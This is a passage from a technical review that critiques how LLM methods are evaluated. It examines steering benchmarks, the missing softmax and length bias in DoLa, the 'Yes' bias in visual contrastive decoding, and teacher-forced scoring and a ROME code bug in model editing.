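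The size of the drop is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 cases for JSON and 18 of 31 for the numbered list, which would put the 95% confidence interval for the drop at roughly 7 to 48 percentage points. Aghzal and colleagues also chose the layer, position and strength that worked best with JSON, which favours that format. Still, more than half of the effect remained with the numbered list, a format the vector had not been built for. A valid action can be useless, so the fix rate doesn't show whether the agent got any closer to finishing its task.

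### A stress test made of multiple-choice questions

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether steering would hold up in practical use. It fixes one steering strength for each method, which then has to pass three gates: it must control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, leave general abilities intact, and keep working when the prompt changes. The paper compares CAA with three other methods on eight behaviours. For refusal, it reports verdicts for CAA and one other method on four models, and all eight combinations failed the first gate.

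The third gate is less informative than it looks. It divides the steered model's score on changed prompts by its score on ordinary ones, and the worst result decides. The score is the average probability of the intended option. These are the results for CAA on refusal:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Role added | Template changed | Base64 | Worst ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.66 (fail) |
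| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.64 (fail) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 (fail) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 (pass) |

Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, gave the worst result in every row. All four models fell to about 0.5, the chance level for two options. The most likely explanation is that models of this size couldn't read the question. If so, the drop isn't evidence about the vector. Gemma passed because it started with the lowest score and so lost the least when it fell to chance. With an added role or a changed template, every model kept at least 92% of its score.

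Ding and colleagues interpret the Base64 results as brittleness in the steering. That would follow only if the unsteered models could still answer the encoded questions, and a ratio of two steered scores doesn't show whether they could. The ratio is also flawed because a vector with no effect would score close to 1 whenever the prompt change didn't affect the model.

Their results on hallucination are better evidence of brittleness. CAA raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.59 to 0.78, and adding a role lowered it to 0.67, though the role might have lowered the unsteered score too. The benchmark is meant to reflect practical use, but it scores every behaviour by multiple choice, so the refusal vector that changed Llama 2's letter choices but not its written answers could score well on it.

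### The case for letters

Letter scores take less computation than free-text ratings. Tan and colleagues' main tests involved about 500 questions in each of 40 datasets, at seven steering strengths on two models, or roughly 280,000 measurements. Each needs one pass through the model, whereas a free-text measurement would need a whole generated answer and a judge to rate it. Letter scores also come out the same every time, while a judge's ratings can depend on how researchers word its instructions, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge.

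Scores on A/B questions can also predict free-text results. Besides steering, Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B directly on the lettered answers. Training towards corrigibility raised its A/B score from 64% to 93% and its free-text rating from 2.82 to 6.49. For coordination with other AIs, the A/B score rose from 30% to 80% and the rating from 0.26 to 3.66. For sycophancy, both fell, the A/B score from 69% to 48% and the rating to zero. They describe this as a failure to carry over to free text, but the training had already failed on the A/B questions.

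A letter score is computed from only two logits, so it can't detect damage to the writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multiples of their vectors made the free text worse, and they limited the strength for that reason. The same strengths might have looked like an improvement if they had measured only the letter score.

A/B answers are therefore a reasonable way to compare many layers or steering strengths for one behaviour, as long as someone then reads the model's free text. This needn't take much work. Panickssery and colleagues rated 50 written answers per condition in 2023, which was enough to show that the refusal vector had no visible effect on the text.

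## Contrastive decoding: a missing softmax and a shift towards Yes

*Contrastive decoding* changes how software turns a model's predictions into tokens, rather than changing the model's hidden states as steering does. It computes two sets of predictions, one deliberately worse, and subtracts the worse from the better. The usual aim is to reduce hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or doesn't match the input.

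The original contrastive decoding method, from 2022, contrasts a large model with a small one. Two later methods need only one model. DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions from the last layer's, and visual contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions for a distorted image from those for the clear image. Both papers report large gains, but much of DoLa's best-known gain came from a missing step in the scoring, and much of the visual method's came from a weak baseline and a tendency to answer "Yes".

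### Late layer minus early layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the idea that factual knowledge enters a model's predictions mainly in the later layers. A model normally predicts the next token from its last layer, but the software can apply the same final step to any layer. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model may favour "Seattle" from early on because it is a plausible city, while "Olympia" only becomes likely near the end. If q_N(x) is the last layer's probability for token x, and q_M(x) is an earlier layer's, DoLa gives the token the score

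F(x) = log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)]

and applies softmax to these scores to get new probabilities. At each step, it picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's.

Suppose "Seattle" rises from 10% in the early layer to 40% in the last, and "Olympia" from 1% to 30%. The ratios are 4 and 30, so between these two tokens, DoLa gives "Olympia" 88% of the probability. But a nonsense token that rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a ratio of 100 and would beat both. The *plausibility constraint* prevents this by keeping a token only if

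q_N(x) ≥ β · (highest q_N of any token)

With β = 0.1, the value in both papers, the cut-off here is 4%, and the nonsense token drops out.

### Three scores for TruthfulQA

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, using three multiple-choice measures. All three start from likelihood scoring. MC1 offers one true answer among several false ones, and the model gets the point if the true answer has the highest likelihood. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability:

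MC2 = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

MC3 measures how well the model ranks the true answers above the false ones.

LLaMA-7B's MC1 baseline of 25.6% is only about two standard errors above guessing. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) and *LoFiT* (2024) both describe MC1 as having four or five options per question. An even mix would put the chance level at (25% + 20%)/2 = 22.5%, almost the same as the 22.6% for the test's real mix. The test has 817 questions, according to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), so the standard error for a guesser is about 1.5 points.

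The chance level for MC2 varies by question. A model that assigned every listed answer the same probability would score the share of those answers that are true.

### A bonus for every extra token

DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%. In a replication, Da Silva and colleagues found that the scoring behind this figure left out the softmax. It summed F over an answer's tokens as if F were a log probability. Unlike a log probability, F can be positive, so an extra token can raise the total instead of lowering it.

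An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the early layer has no idea what comes next and gives all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary the same probability. Then

F(x) = log q_N(x) + log 32,000 = log q_N(x) + 10.4

Softmax would remove the constant and return the model's ordinary probabilities, so DoLa would have no effect. Without softmax, each token in an answer adds 10.4 to the answer's score.

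One of the questions Chuang and colleagues discuss is how long to wait before reporting a missing person. With invented answers and log probabilities, the scores might be:

| Answer | Tokens | Sum of log probabilities | Sum of F, no softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24 hours" (false) | 3 | −3 | 28.2 |
| "You can file a report straight away" (true) | 8 | −12 | 71.2 |

The long answer is less likely than the short one, both in total and per token, but without softmax it scores 43 higher. MC2 for this question rises from almost 0 to almost 1, although the model's predictions are the same.

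Da Silva and colleagues found questions in TruthfulQA where the true answer scored highest because it was the longest. The test is vulnerable to such shortcuts. According to *Truth Neurons* (2025), a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% of the multiple-choice items right without seeing the questions. That paper uses a newer version of the test, with one true and one false answer per question.

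To check that length was responsible, Da Silva and colleagues took the last layer's logits, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each and summed them without softmax. This procedure uses no early layer, so it can't benefit from contrasting layers. The table shows MC2 in percent.

| Model | Baseline | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Plain logits plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
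| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

For LLaMA-7B, a length bonus alone almost exactly matches DoLa without softmax. Omitting the softmax would also have made DoLa seem to improve the truthfulness of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo by 14 to 22 points, when none of them gains more than half a point with it included.

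Chuang and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they deliberately left out the softmax. They did so only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because leaving it out gave higher scores. The appendix also gives LLaMA-7B's MC2 with softmax as 52.2%, which agrees with the replication. The missing step therefore accounts for half the gain (11.6 of 23.2 points). But a higher score is a poor reason to prefer a scoring rule, because we can't tell from the score whether the rule measures the right thing.

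In Chuang and colleagues' main results, MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points for the three larger LLaMA models, while MC1 changed by between −1.2 and +0.6. They attribute a fall in MC1 for the 33B model to the metric, a "winner takes all" measure that fluctuates more. But these models had hardly become better at picking the true answer, and a large rise in MC2 alone is hard to interpret as greater truthfulness.

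### What remains after normalisation

Of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested with softmax, only LLaMA-7B and Pythia clearly gained from DoLa. LLaMA-7B's MC1 score rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, and Pythia's rose from 22.5% to 26.1%. The score of the largest model, Qwen 2 72B, fell from 44.2% to 39.2%. The paper gives two baselines for Qwen 2 7B, 39% in one table and 35.5% in another, so it is unclear whether DoLa slightly hurt or slightly helped that model.

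Even the LLaMA-7B gain appeared only with the constraint switched off (β = 0). MC1 was 31.8% at that setting, but 25.5%, no better than the baseline, at β = 0.1. Chuang and colleagues report using β = 0.1 in the original paper, but their scores with softmax (31.9%, 52.2% and 28.2% on the three measures) almost match the replication's at β = 0 (31.8%, 52.0% and 28.0%), so they probably computed them without the constraint.

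The constraint makes little sense in likelihood scoring because the answer's text is already fixed. The original set-up gives any token below the cut-off a score of −1,000, so the highest-scoring answer is usually the one with the fewest such tokens, whatever the contrast adds.

MC2 can also rise when the scoring becomes less informative. With β at 0.9, Pythia's MC2 was 51.3%, 14 points above its baseline, while its MC1 was 21.4%, slightly below chance. A model that assigns more probability to popular falsehoods than to true answers has a low MC2, so making its scores more random can raise MC2 without adding any knowledge. This may explain some of the 11-point MC2 gain that LLaMA-7B keeps with softmax, though its higher MC1 suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

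Da Silva and colleagues offer an explanation for the missing gains in newer models. In most models they tested, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and then rose at the same late layer. The early layers therefore contain nothing useful to subtract. Mistral's MC2 is 48.2% with DoLa and 48.1% without, which is close to the extreme case above, in which softmax returns the original predictions.

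The missing softmax doesn't affect the DoLa paper's results on FACTOR, which asks models to pick the accurate continuation of a long passage. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on FACTOR's news articles from 58.3% to 62.0%. The replication found a similar rise for that model, but none of the other nine models gained more than one point.

The 12 to 17 points in the paper's abstract come from a different test, in which models write their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions and a trained GPT-3 model judges them. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 40.8% for LLaMA-7B and from 31.7% to 49.1% for LLaMA-33B. However, LLaMA-33B's share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Without DoLa, LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, which counts as truthful but uninformative, and DoLa cut this to 8.2%. Part of this gain therefore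 comes from answering more often, though an answer is usually more useful than a refusal. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat the test because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models it needs.

### Clear image minus distorted image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, apply the same idea to models that answer questions about pictures. They add random noise to the picture, so that the model has to rely more on what usually goes with what. Shown a black banana through enough noise, a model expects it to be yellow. Subtracting these predictions should leave more of what the model actually sees. If v is the clear image, v′ the distorted one and x the question, the new probabilities are

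softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | v, x) − α · logit(y | v′, x)]

They set α to 1 and add the plausibility constraint, with β = 0.1, based on the clear image.

Their main test, POPE, asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for half of them. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from common objects (popular), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (adversarial). With pictures from three collections (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA), this gives nine sets of 3,000 questions. On the random COCO set, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%.

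On a yes/no question, only the margin m matters, which is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". With α = 1, the method changes it to

m + (m − m′)

where m′ is the margin for the distorted image. Suppose the picture contains a small cup that the model half notices, so m is −0.5 and it would answer "No". Noise hides the cup completely and m′ is −2. The new margin is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, and the model correctly answers "Yes". If there is no cup, noise has no cup to hide, so the margin should stay roughly where it was.

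Subtracting the distorted predictions could amplify faint evidence. But if noise makes the model more likely to say "No" whether or not the object is there, the subtraction pushes every answer towards "Yes".

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found such a shift towards "Yes" in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and reported how often LLaVA-7B answered "Yes". Because "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, we can also work out how often the model answered "Yes" when the object was present (accuracy + share of "Yes" answers − 50%) and when it was absent (share of "Yes" answers − accuracy + 50%). All figures are percentages.

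| Set and method | Accuracy | Said "Yes" | Present objects recognised | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO random, contrastive | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO random, distorted image only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial, contrastive | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
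| GQA adversarial, distorted image only | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 |

The push towards "Yes" raised accuracy by 1.5 points on the COCO set, where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely, and lowered it by 2.9 points on the GQA set, where the model already answered "Yes" slightly too often. On both sets, the method, which is meant to reduce hallucination, made the model report more objects that weren't there, almost four times as many on COCO. The greedy decoding results in Leng and colleagues' supplement imply nearly the same rise, from 2.1% to 7.6%.

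The results for distorted images also count against the theory behind the method, which predicts that noise makes the model hallucinate more. With noisy images, the model reported slightly fewer absent objects and missed many more of the objects that were present. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model counted 3, then 2, then 0 pieces of fruit as the noise increased.

The model didn't get better at telling present objects from absent ones either. Its d′, which measures this ability, fell from about 2.75 to 2.45 on the COCO set and stayed near 1.75 on the GQA set.

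### Close calls turned into Yes

To test whether a push towards "Yes" could explain the gain, Yin and colleagues built two crude substitutes. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close:

|P(Yes) − P(No)| < τ

On the random COCO set, this rule reached 89.6% accuracy, a point above contrastive decoding. The model recognised almost as many of the objects present (83.8%) as it did with contrastive decoding, and reported fewer absent ones (4.6%). On the adversarial GQA set, the rule reduced accuracy even more than contrastive decoding did, to 76.4%. Adding the extra line to the prompt gained only half a point for LLaVA-7B on the random COCO set, but the 13B version reached 90.2% with it, against 89.2% with contrastive decoding.

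Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two interventions change the same answers. The vector that pushed Llama towards "contradiction" raised the same problem. If contrastive decoding uses useful information about a picture, the size of its push should vary between questions in a way that a fixed push can't match.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tests this more directly by adding the same constant to every margin. The best constant was +0.84, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.3. With it, LLaVA-7B's accuracy on the COCO questions was 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for the best contrastive method. The constant was tuned on the test itself, but tuning a single number on thousands of questions should cause little overfitting.

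The contrast might still carry some information that is hidden because its average push towards Yes is too large. To test this, one could subtract the average push from every question and check whether the remaining variation between questions helps.

An initial lean towards "No" only partly explains when contrastive decoding improves accuracy, although Yin and colleagues say the gains depend on it. On the random A-OKVQA set, LLaVA-7B answered "Yes" 45.1% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised this to 52.0%, closer to the correct 50%, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. The same happened on the random GQA set. Moving the share of "Yes" answers towards 50% doesn't improve accuracy if at least as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

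Contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-7B's greedy accuracy on two of the nine sets, both from COCO, and lowered it on the other seven. The average fell from 84.8% to 83.3%. Other work confirms that the skew in "Yes" answers varies with the data. For example, *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a skew especially on GQA and another set outside the usual training data.

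### A baseline that answers at random

The gain with greedy decoding on the random COCO set is about 1.5 points, but Leng and colleagues' main result there is 4.4 points. The difference comes mostly from their baseline, which used direct sampling, where each token is picked at random according to its probability. If a model gives "No" a 70% probability and "Yes" 30%, greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers "Yes" three times in ten. On a yes/no question, this randomness mostly adds errors.

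Leng and colleagues chose sampling as a constant baseline for all their experiments and noted that other settings might score higher. Their supplement compares several settings on the random COCO set:

| Decoding | Without contrast (%) | With contrast (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.5, top 50 tokens | 79.3 | 87.0 | 7.7 |
| Direct sampling | 83.3 | 87.7 | 4.4 |
| Sampling from the top 90% of probability | 84.9 | 87.8 | 2.9 |
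| Sampling, temperature 0.7, top 50 tokens | 85.2 | 87.9 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |

A higher temperature makes sampling more random. The scores with contrast all lie within 1.5 points of each other, while those without it vary by almost 8 points. The size of the reported gain therefore depends mainly on how random the baseline's sampling is. Leng and colleagues present the table as evidence that the method works with every sampling strategy, which is true for this set of questions.

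The plausibility constraint protects contrastive decoding's scores from some of the randomness of sampling. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model asked about a mobile phone gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Direct sampling therefore gives the wrong answer, "Yes", 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes any answer below 9.12% without using the distorted image, so the model always answers "No".

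Yin and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe it as reducing sampling to greedy search. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes the less likely answer only if its probability is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the two answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, both remain and the model still samples between them. In their results on the three COCO sets, adding the constraint to LLaVA-7B's ordinary sampling closed about half the gap to greedy decoding.

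A stricter constraint should close more of the gap. In another test by Leng and colleagues, on the perception questions of the MME benchmark, contrastive decoding scored 1,299 with β = 0, 1,341 with β = 0.1 and 1,474 with β = 0.5. Yin and colleagues report 1,475 for the same model with greedy decoding and no contrast. The best contrastive score is therefore no higher than a greedy baseline, though the two papers' set-ups may differ.

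### How much of the gain the constraint explains

Yin and colleagues claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain under sampling. These are LLaVA-7B's accuracies in percent, with their greedy scores for comparison:

| Set | Sampling | Sampling with constraint | Contrastive, sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
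| COCO random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| COCO adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| A-OKVQA random | 84.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| Average of all nine | 80.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 84.8 |

On the popular GQA set, the constraint alone gives 1.3 of the 1.4 points, which fits the claim. On the random GQA set, it gives only 1.6 of 2.8, and on the random COCO set, 1.8 of 4.2. On the other two sets listed, it does better alone than with the contrast. Averaged over all nine sets, it gives 1.6 of 1.8 points, so "nearly all" is fair for this model overall but not for every set. For LLaVA-13B, the average is 1.5 of 2.3 points, less than two thirds.

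The part of the gain that the constraint doesn't explain is largest on the random and popular COCO sets, where LLaVA-7B outputs "Yes" too rarely and a push towards "Yes" helps most. Explaining Leng and colleagues' COCO results therefore requires both the constraint and the shift towards "Yes". Small differences in the table could be noise, since sampled accuracies in the original paper typically varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

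The comparison with greedy decoding matters more when deciding whether to use the method. Plain greedy decoding beat sampled contrastive decoding on seven of the nine sets, tied on one and lost by 0.7 points on the random COCO set. It also needs only one pass through the model per token, because it doesn't process a second image.

A yes/no test can't show whether the method helps a model describe a picture in its own words. Leng and colleagues had GPT-4V rate answers to 60 open questions, and LLaVA's accuracy rating rose from 3.23 to 4.15 out of 10 with contrastive decoding, though the baseline was again sampled. Yin and colleagues tested descriptions with CHAIR, which measures the share that mention an object that isn't in the picture. Contrastive decoding raised that share from 21.6% to 25.4% compared with greedy decoding, and from 23.2% to 25.8% compared with sampling. Sampling with the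 constraint alone lowered it to 22.4%.

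## Model editing scored with the correct answer fed in

DoLa's best-known result depended on how the scoring code added up the tokens of an answer. The usual scoring in model editing goes further and shows the model most of the correct answer. The errors here are mainly in the score after the edit. The baseline is less of a problem because editing papers often insert invented facts, and an unedited model should score low on them.

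### Writing a false fact into one matrix

ROME comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. At the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle", the matrix receives a vector k (the key). Its output Wk (the value) carries what the model recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that makes "Paris" the likely answer, and then changes the matrix to

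W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, which helps keep the edit from changing other facts. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v*. A subject's key varies with the words before it, so ROME averages k over 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject.

The same paper introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that models consider unlikely. It measures reliability and generalisation by how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, and locality by how often the true answer still wins for similar subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

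| Measure | Before editing (%) | After ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 22.2 | 100.0 |
| Generalisation | 24.7 | 96.4 |
| Locality | 78.1 | 75.4 |

Chance in a comparison between two answers is 50%. The unedited model scores far lower, at 22.2%, because it usually gives the true answer a higher probability than the false new one. The measure is weak because a new answer with a probability of 2% passes if the old one has 1%, even if the model would write something else entirely. This hardly matters for ROME's single edits, where the new answer led by 98 percentage points on average. An older editor called KE passed 84.3% of the time, but its average lead was only 34 points.

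### A wrong answer worth two thirds

Many later papers score the answer token by token, using a technique from model training called *teacher forcing*. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* describes it, the software appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads off the model's prediction at each position in the answer. Every prediction after the first therefore follows correct tokens, even if the model would have written something else.

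Suppose an edit should teach a model that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics, but the edit fails and the model would still say "Albert Einstein". If each name is one token, teacher forcing gives this result:

| Answer so far, supplied by the software | Model's next token | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Albert | Wilhelm | No |
| Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad | Yes |
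| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | Yes |

The usual score is the *match ratio*, the share of predicted tokens that match the correct answer, so this failed edit scores 2/3. Without the correct answer fed in, the model would have written "Albert Einstein" and scored 0. Only the first prediction tested whether the model could name the winner, because "Wilhelm" makes the remaining tokens easy to predict.

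Teacher forcing also reveals the answer's length. The model makes exactly three predictions, so nobody sees whether it would have stopped after "Röntgen".

The inflation comes from combining teacher forcing with partial credit. If the scorer required every token to match, teacher forcing would give the same score as greedy decoding with the same prompt and length, because the teacher-forced predictions are all correct exactly when greedy decoding produces the correct answer unaided.

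The unedited model benefits too. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE, a set of short factual questions, before and after applying three recent editors:

| Model | Teacher forcing (%) | Free generation, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 |

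All the scores are lower under free generation than under teacher forcing, but the gains are larger for AlphaEdit (59.9 points, against 50.4) and RLEdit (54.4, against 47.9). Teacher forcing can therefore inflate the final score without inflating the gain.

### The Mirage of Model Editing

*The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough study of these scoring habits. They built QAEdit, a test of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b using only the questions each model had got wrong, 10,213 to 12,715 per model, so the baseline is zero. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

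Their realistic evaluation adds a short instruction to answer the question and lets the model generate freely until it produces a stop marker, such as a full stop or line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is correct. The table compares this with the usual editing evaluation for Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Method | How it edits | Usual evaluation (%) | Realistic evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
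| FT-M | Trains selected weights on the new answer | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | Changes one matrix | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | Spreads the change over several layers | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | Has a second network predict the change | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | Sends edited facts to a side memory | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | Looks up stored corrections | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | | 96.8 | 38.5 |

The paper's main result is an average of 38.5%, but the individual results range from almost zero to 61%. GRACE and WISE looked better than ROME under the usual evaluation.

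The new questions explain little of the drop. Averaged over the three models, reliability fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, but also from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

### Four changes to the scoring

To find out which part of the evaluation mattered, Yang and colleagues tested five of the methods on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. This table uses their results to show the change from the usual evaluation to the realistic one in four steps. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

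| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Generate freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Replace match ratio with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Stop naturally, not at the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

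In this order, the changes lower the score by 17, 19, 7 and 20 points on average. The effect of each change depends heavily on the order, as it did for the prompt and parser in Hu and colleagues' arithmetic audit. If the instruction comes last, free generation lowers the average by only 4 points and the judge by 2.5, while natural stopping lowers it by 61. Adding the instruction then raises the average by almost 5 points, probably because it helps the models to stop. FT-M shows this most clearly. Without the instruction, it scores 100% when the software cuts the output at the correct length and 20.2% when it doesn't.

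The GRACE results give the best measure of how much teacher forcing reveals the correct answer. The instruction changes the prompt enough that GRACE seems not to apply its stored corrections, so the model behaves almost as if it were unedited. It gets 0.3% of the answers right according to the judge, but scores 41.2% with teacher forcing and partial credit.

The drop from natural stopping is harder to interpret. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the edited model keeps repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In another, it gives the expected name, Mary Kom, then adds an irrelevant fact about boxing. A user could fairly complain about the repetition, but it doesn't show that the edit failed to insert the fact. Part of the gap between 54.5% and 34.4% therefore comes from the model not stopping after a correct answer. The gap is also a net figure, because cutting the output at the correct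 answer's length would fail an answer that began with "The winner was", even if the correct name came next.

Gu and colleagues object to the judge for a related reason. The correct answers in most editing tests have fewer than five tokens, while templates like Yang and colleagues' often allow outputs of up to 512 tokens. They argue that having a judge compare texts of such different lengths introduces considerable bias. The realistic scores reasonably estimate how often an edited model gives a usable answer, but they probably underestimate how often the edit stored the new fact.

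### A thousand edits in a row

Real corrections accumulate, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits to each model one after another and tested all of them at the end. Average reliability under the realistic evaluation fell to 9.3%. (They describe this as the average without FT-M, but it includes FT-M. Without it, their table gives less than 3%.)

FT-M kept 40.5% of its edits on average, compared with 95.3% under the usual evaluation. After FT-M editing, Llama-3-8b kept its previous answers to only 0.4% of unrelated questions. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact but got only about 2% of the edited questions right.

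Some methods' collapse was visible even under the usual evaluation, which uses teacher forcing. ROME scored between 3% and 11%, and MEND scored zero. The gap was larger for WISE, which averaged 69% with teacher forcing and 11% without it.

Making edits in batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it applied all 1,000 together, but hurt FT-M. No combination reached 30% on Llama-3-8b.

### Two keys in ROME's code

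Some of ROME's earlier collapses were due to an error in its software. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked into edits after which a model could only repeat a single word. They found nothing in the method's equations to explain them, but the released code did not match the equations. In some places it used the averaged key k, and in others the key k₀ from the original prompt without any random text:

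W′ = W + (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀]

Usually the two keys are similar and the mistake is harmless. If they differ enough, the denominator comes close to zero and the change to the weights becomes enormous.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently reports the same fault and identifies when it occurs. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. Nearly all the edits that broke the model had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token's hidden state is very different from those of later tokens, possibly because it has no earlier text to draw on. The worst of these edits raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 49 to 25,909. When the averaged key was used throughout, the highest perplexity was 52.

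Gupta and colleagues then made 5,000 CounterFact edits in a row to GPT-J with both the original and the repaired ROME code. The repair raised reliability from 62.4% to 97.9% and generalisation from 59.1% to 96.2%, so the bug had made ROME look much worse at sequential editing than it is.

The repair has limits, as locality after the 5,000 edits was 59.5%, not far above the 50% chance level. Yang and colleagues had already used the repaired code in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, where ROME still failed after 1,000 edits. The two studies used different models and datasets, and also different measures. Gupta and colleagues' test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, which can be true even if the model no longer writes usable text.

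The repaired code no longer damages the model on the prompts that used to break it, but it seldom inserts the fact. Reliability on these prompts was 5% to 31% across three models, because the edit used keys with random text in front and the test prompts had none. Adding random text to the test prompts raised reliability to between 91% and 100%, although generalisation stayed below 33%. The edit had stored the facts, but the model produced them only for prompts laid out like those used in the edit.

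### Methods that hold up under free generation

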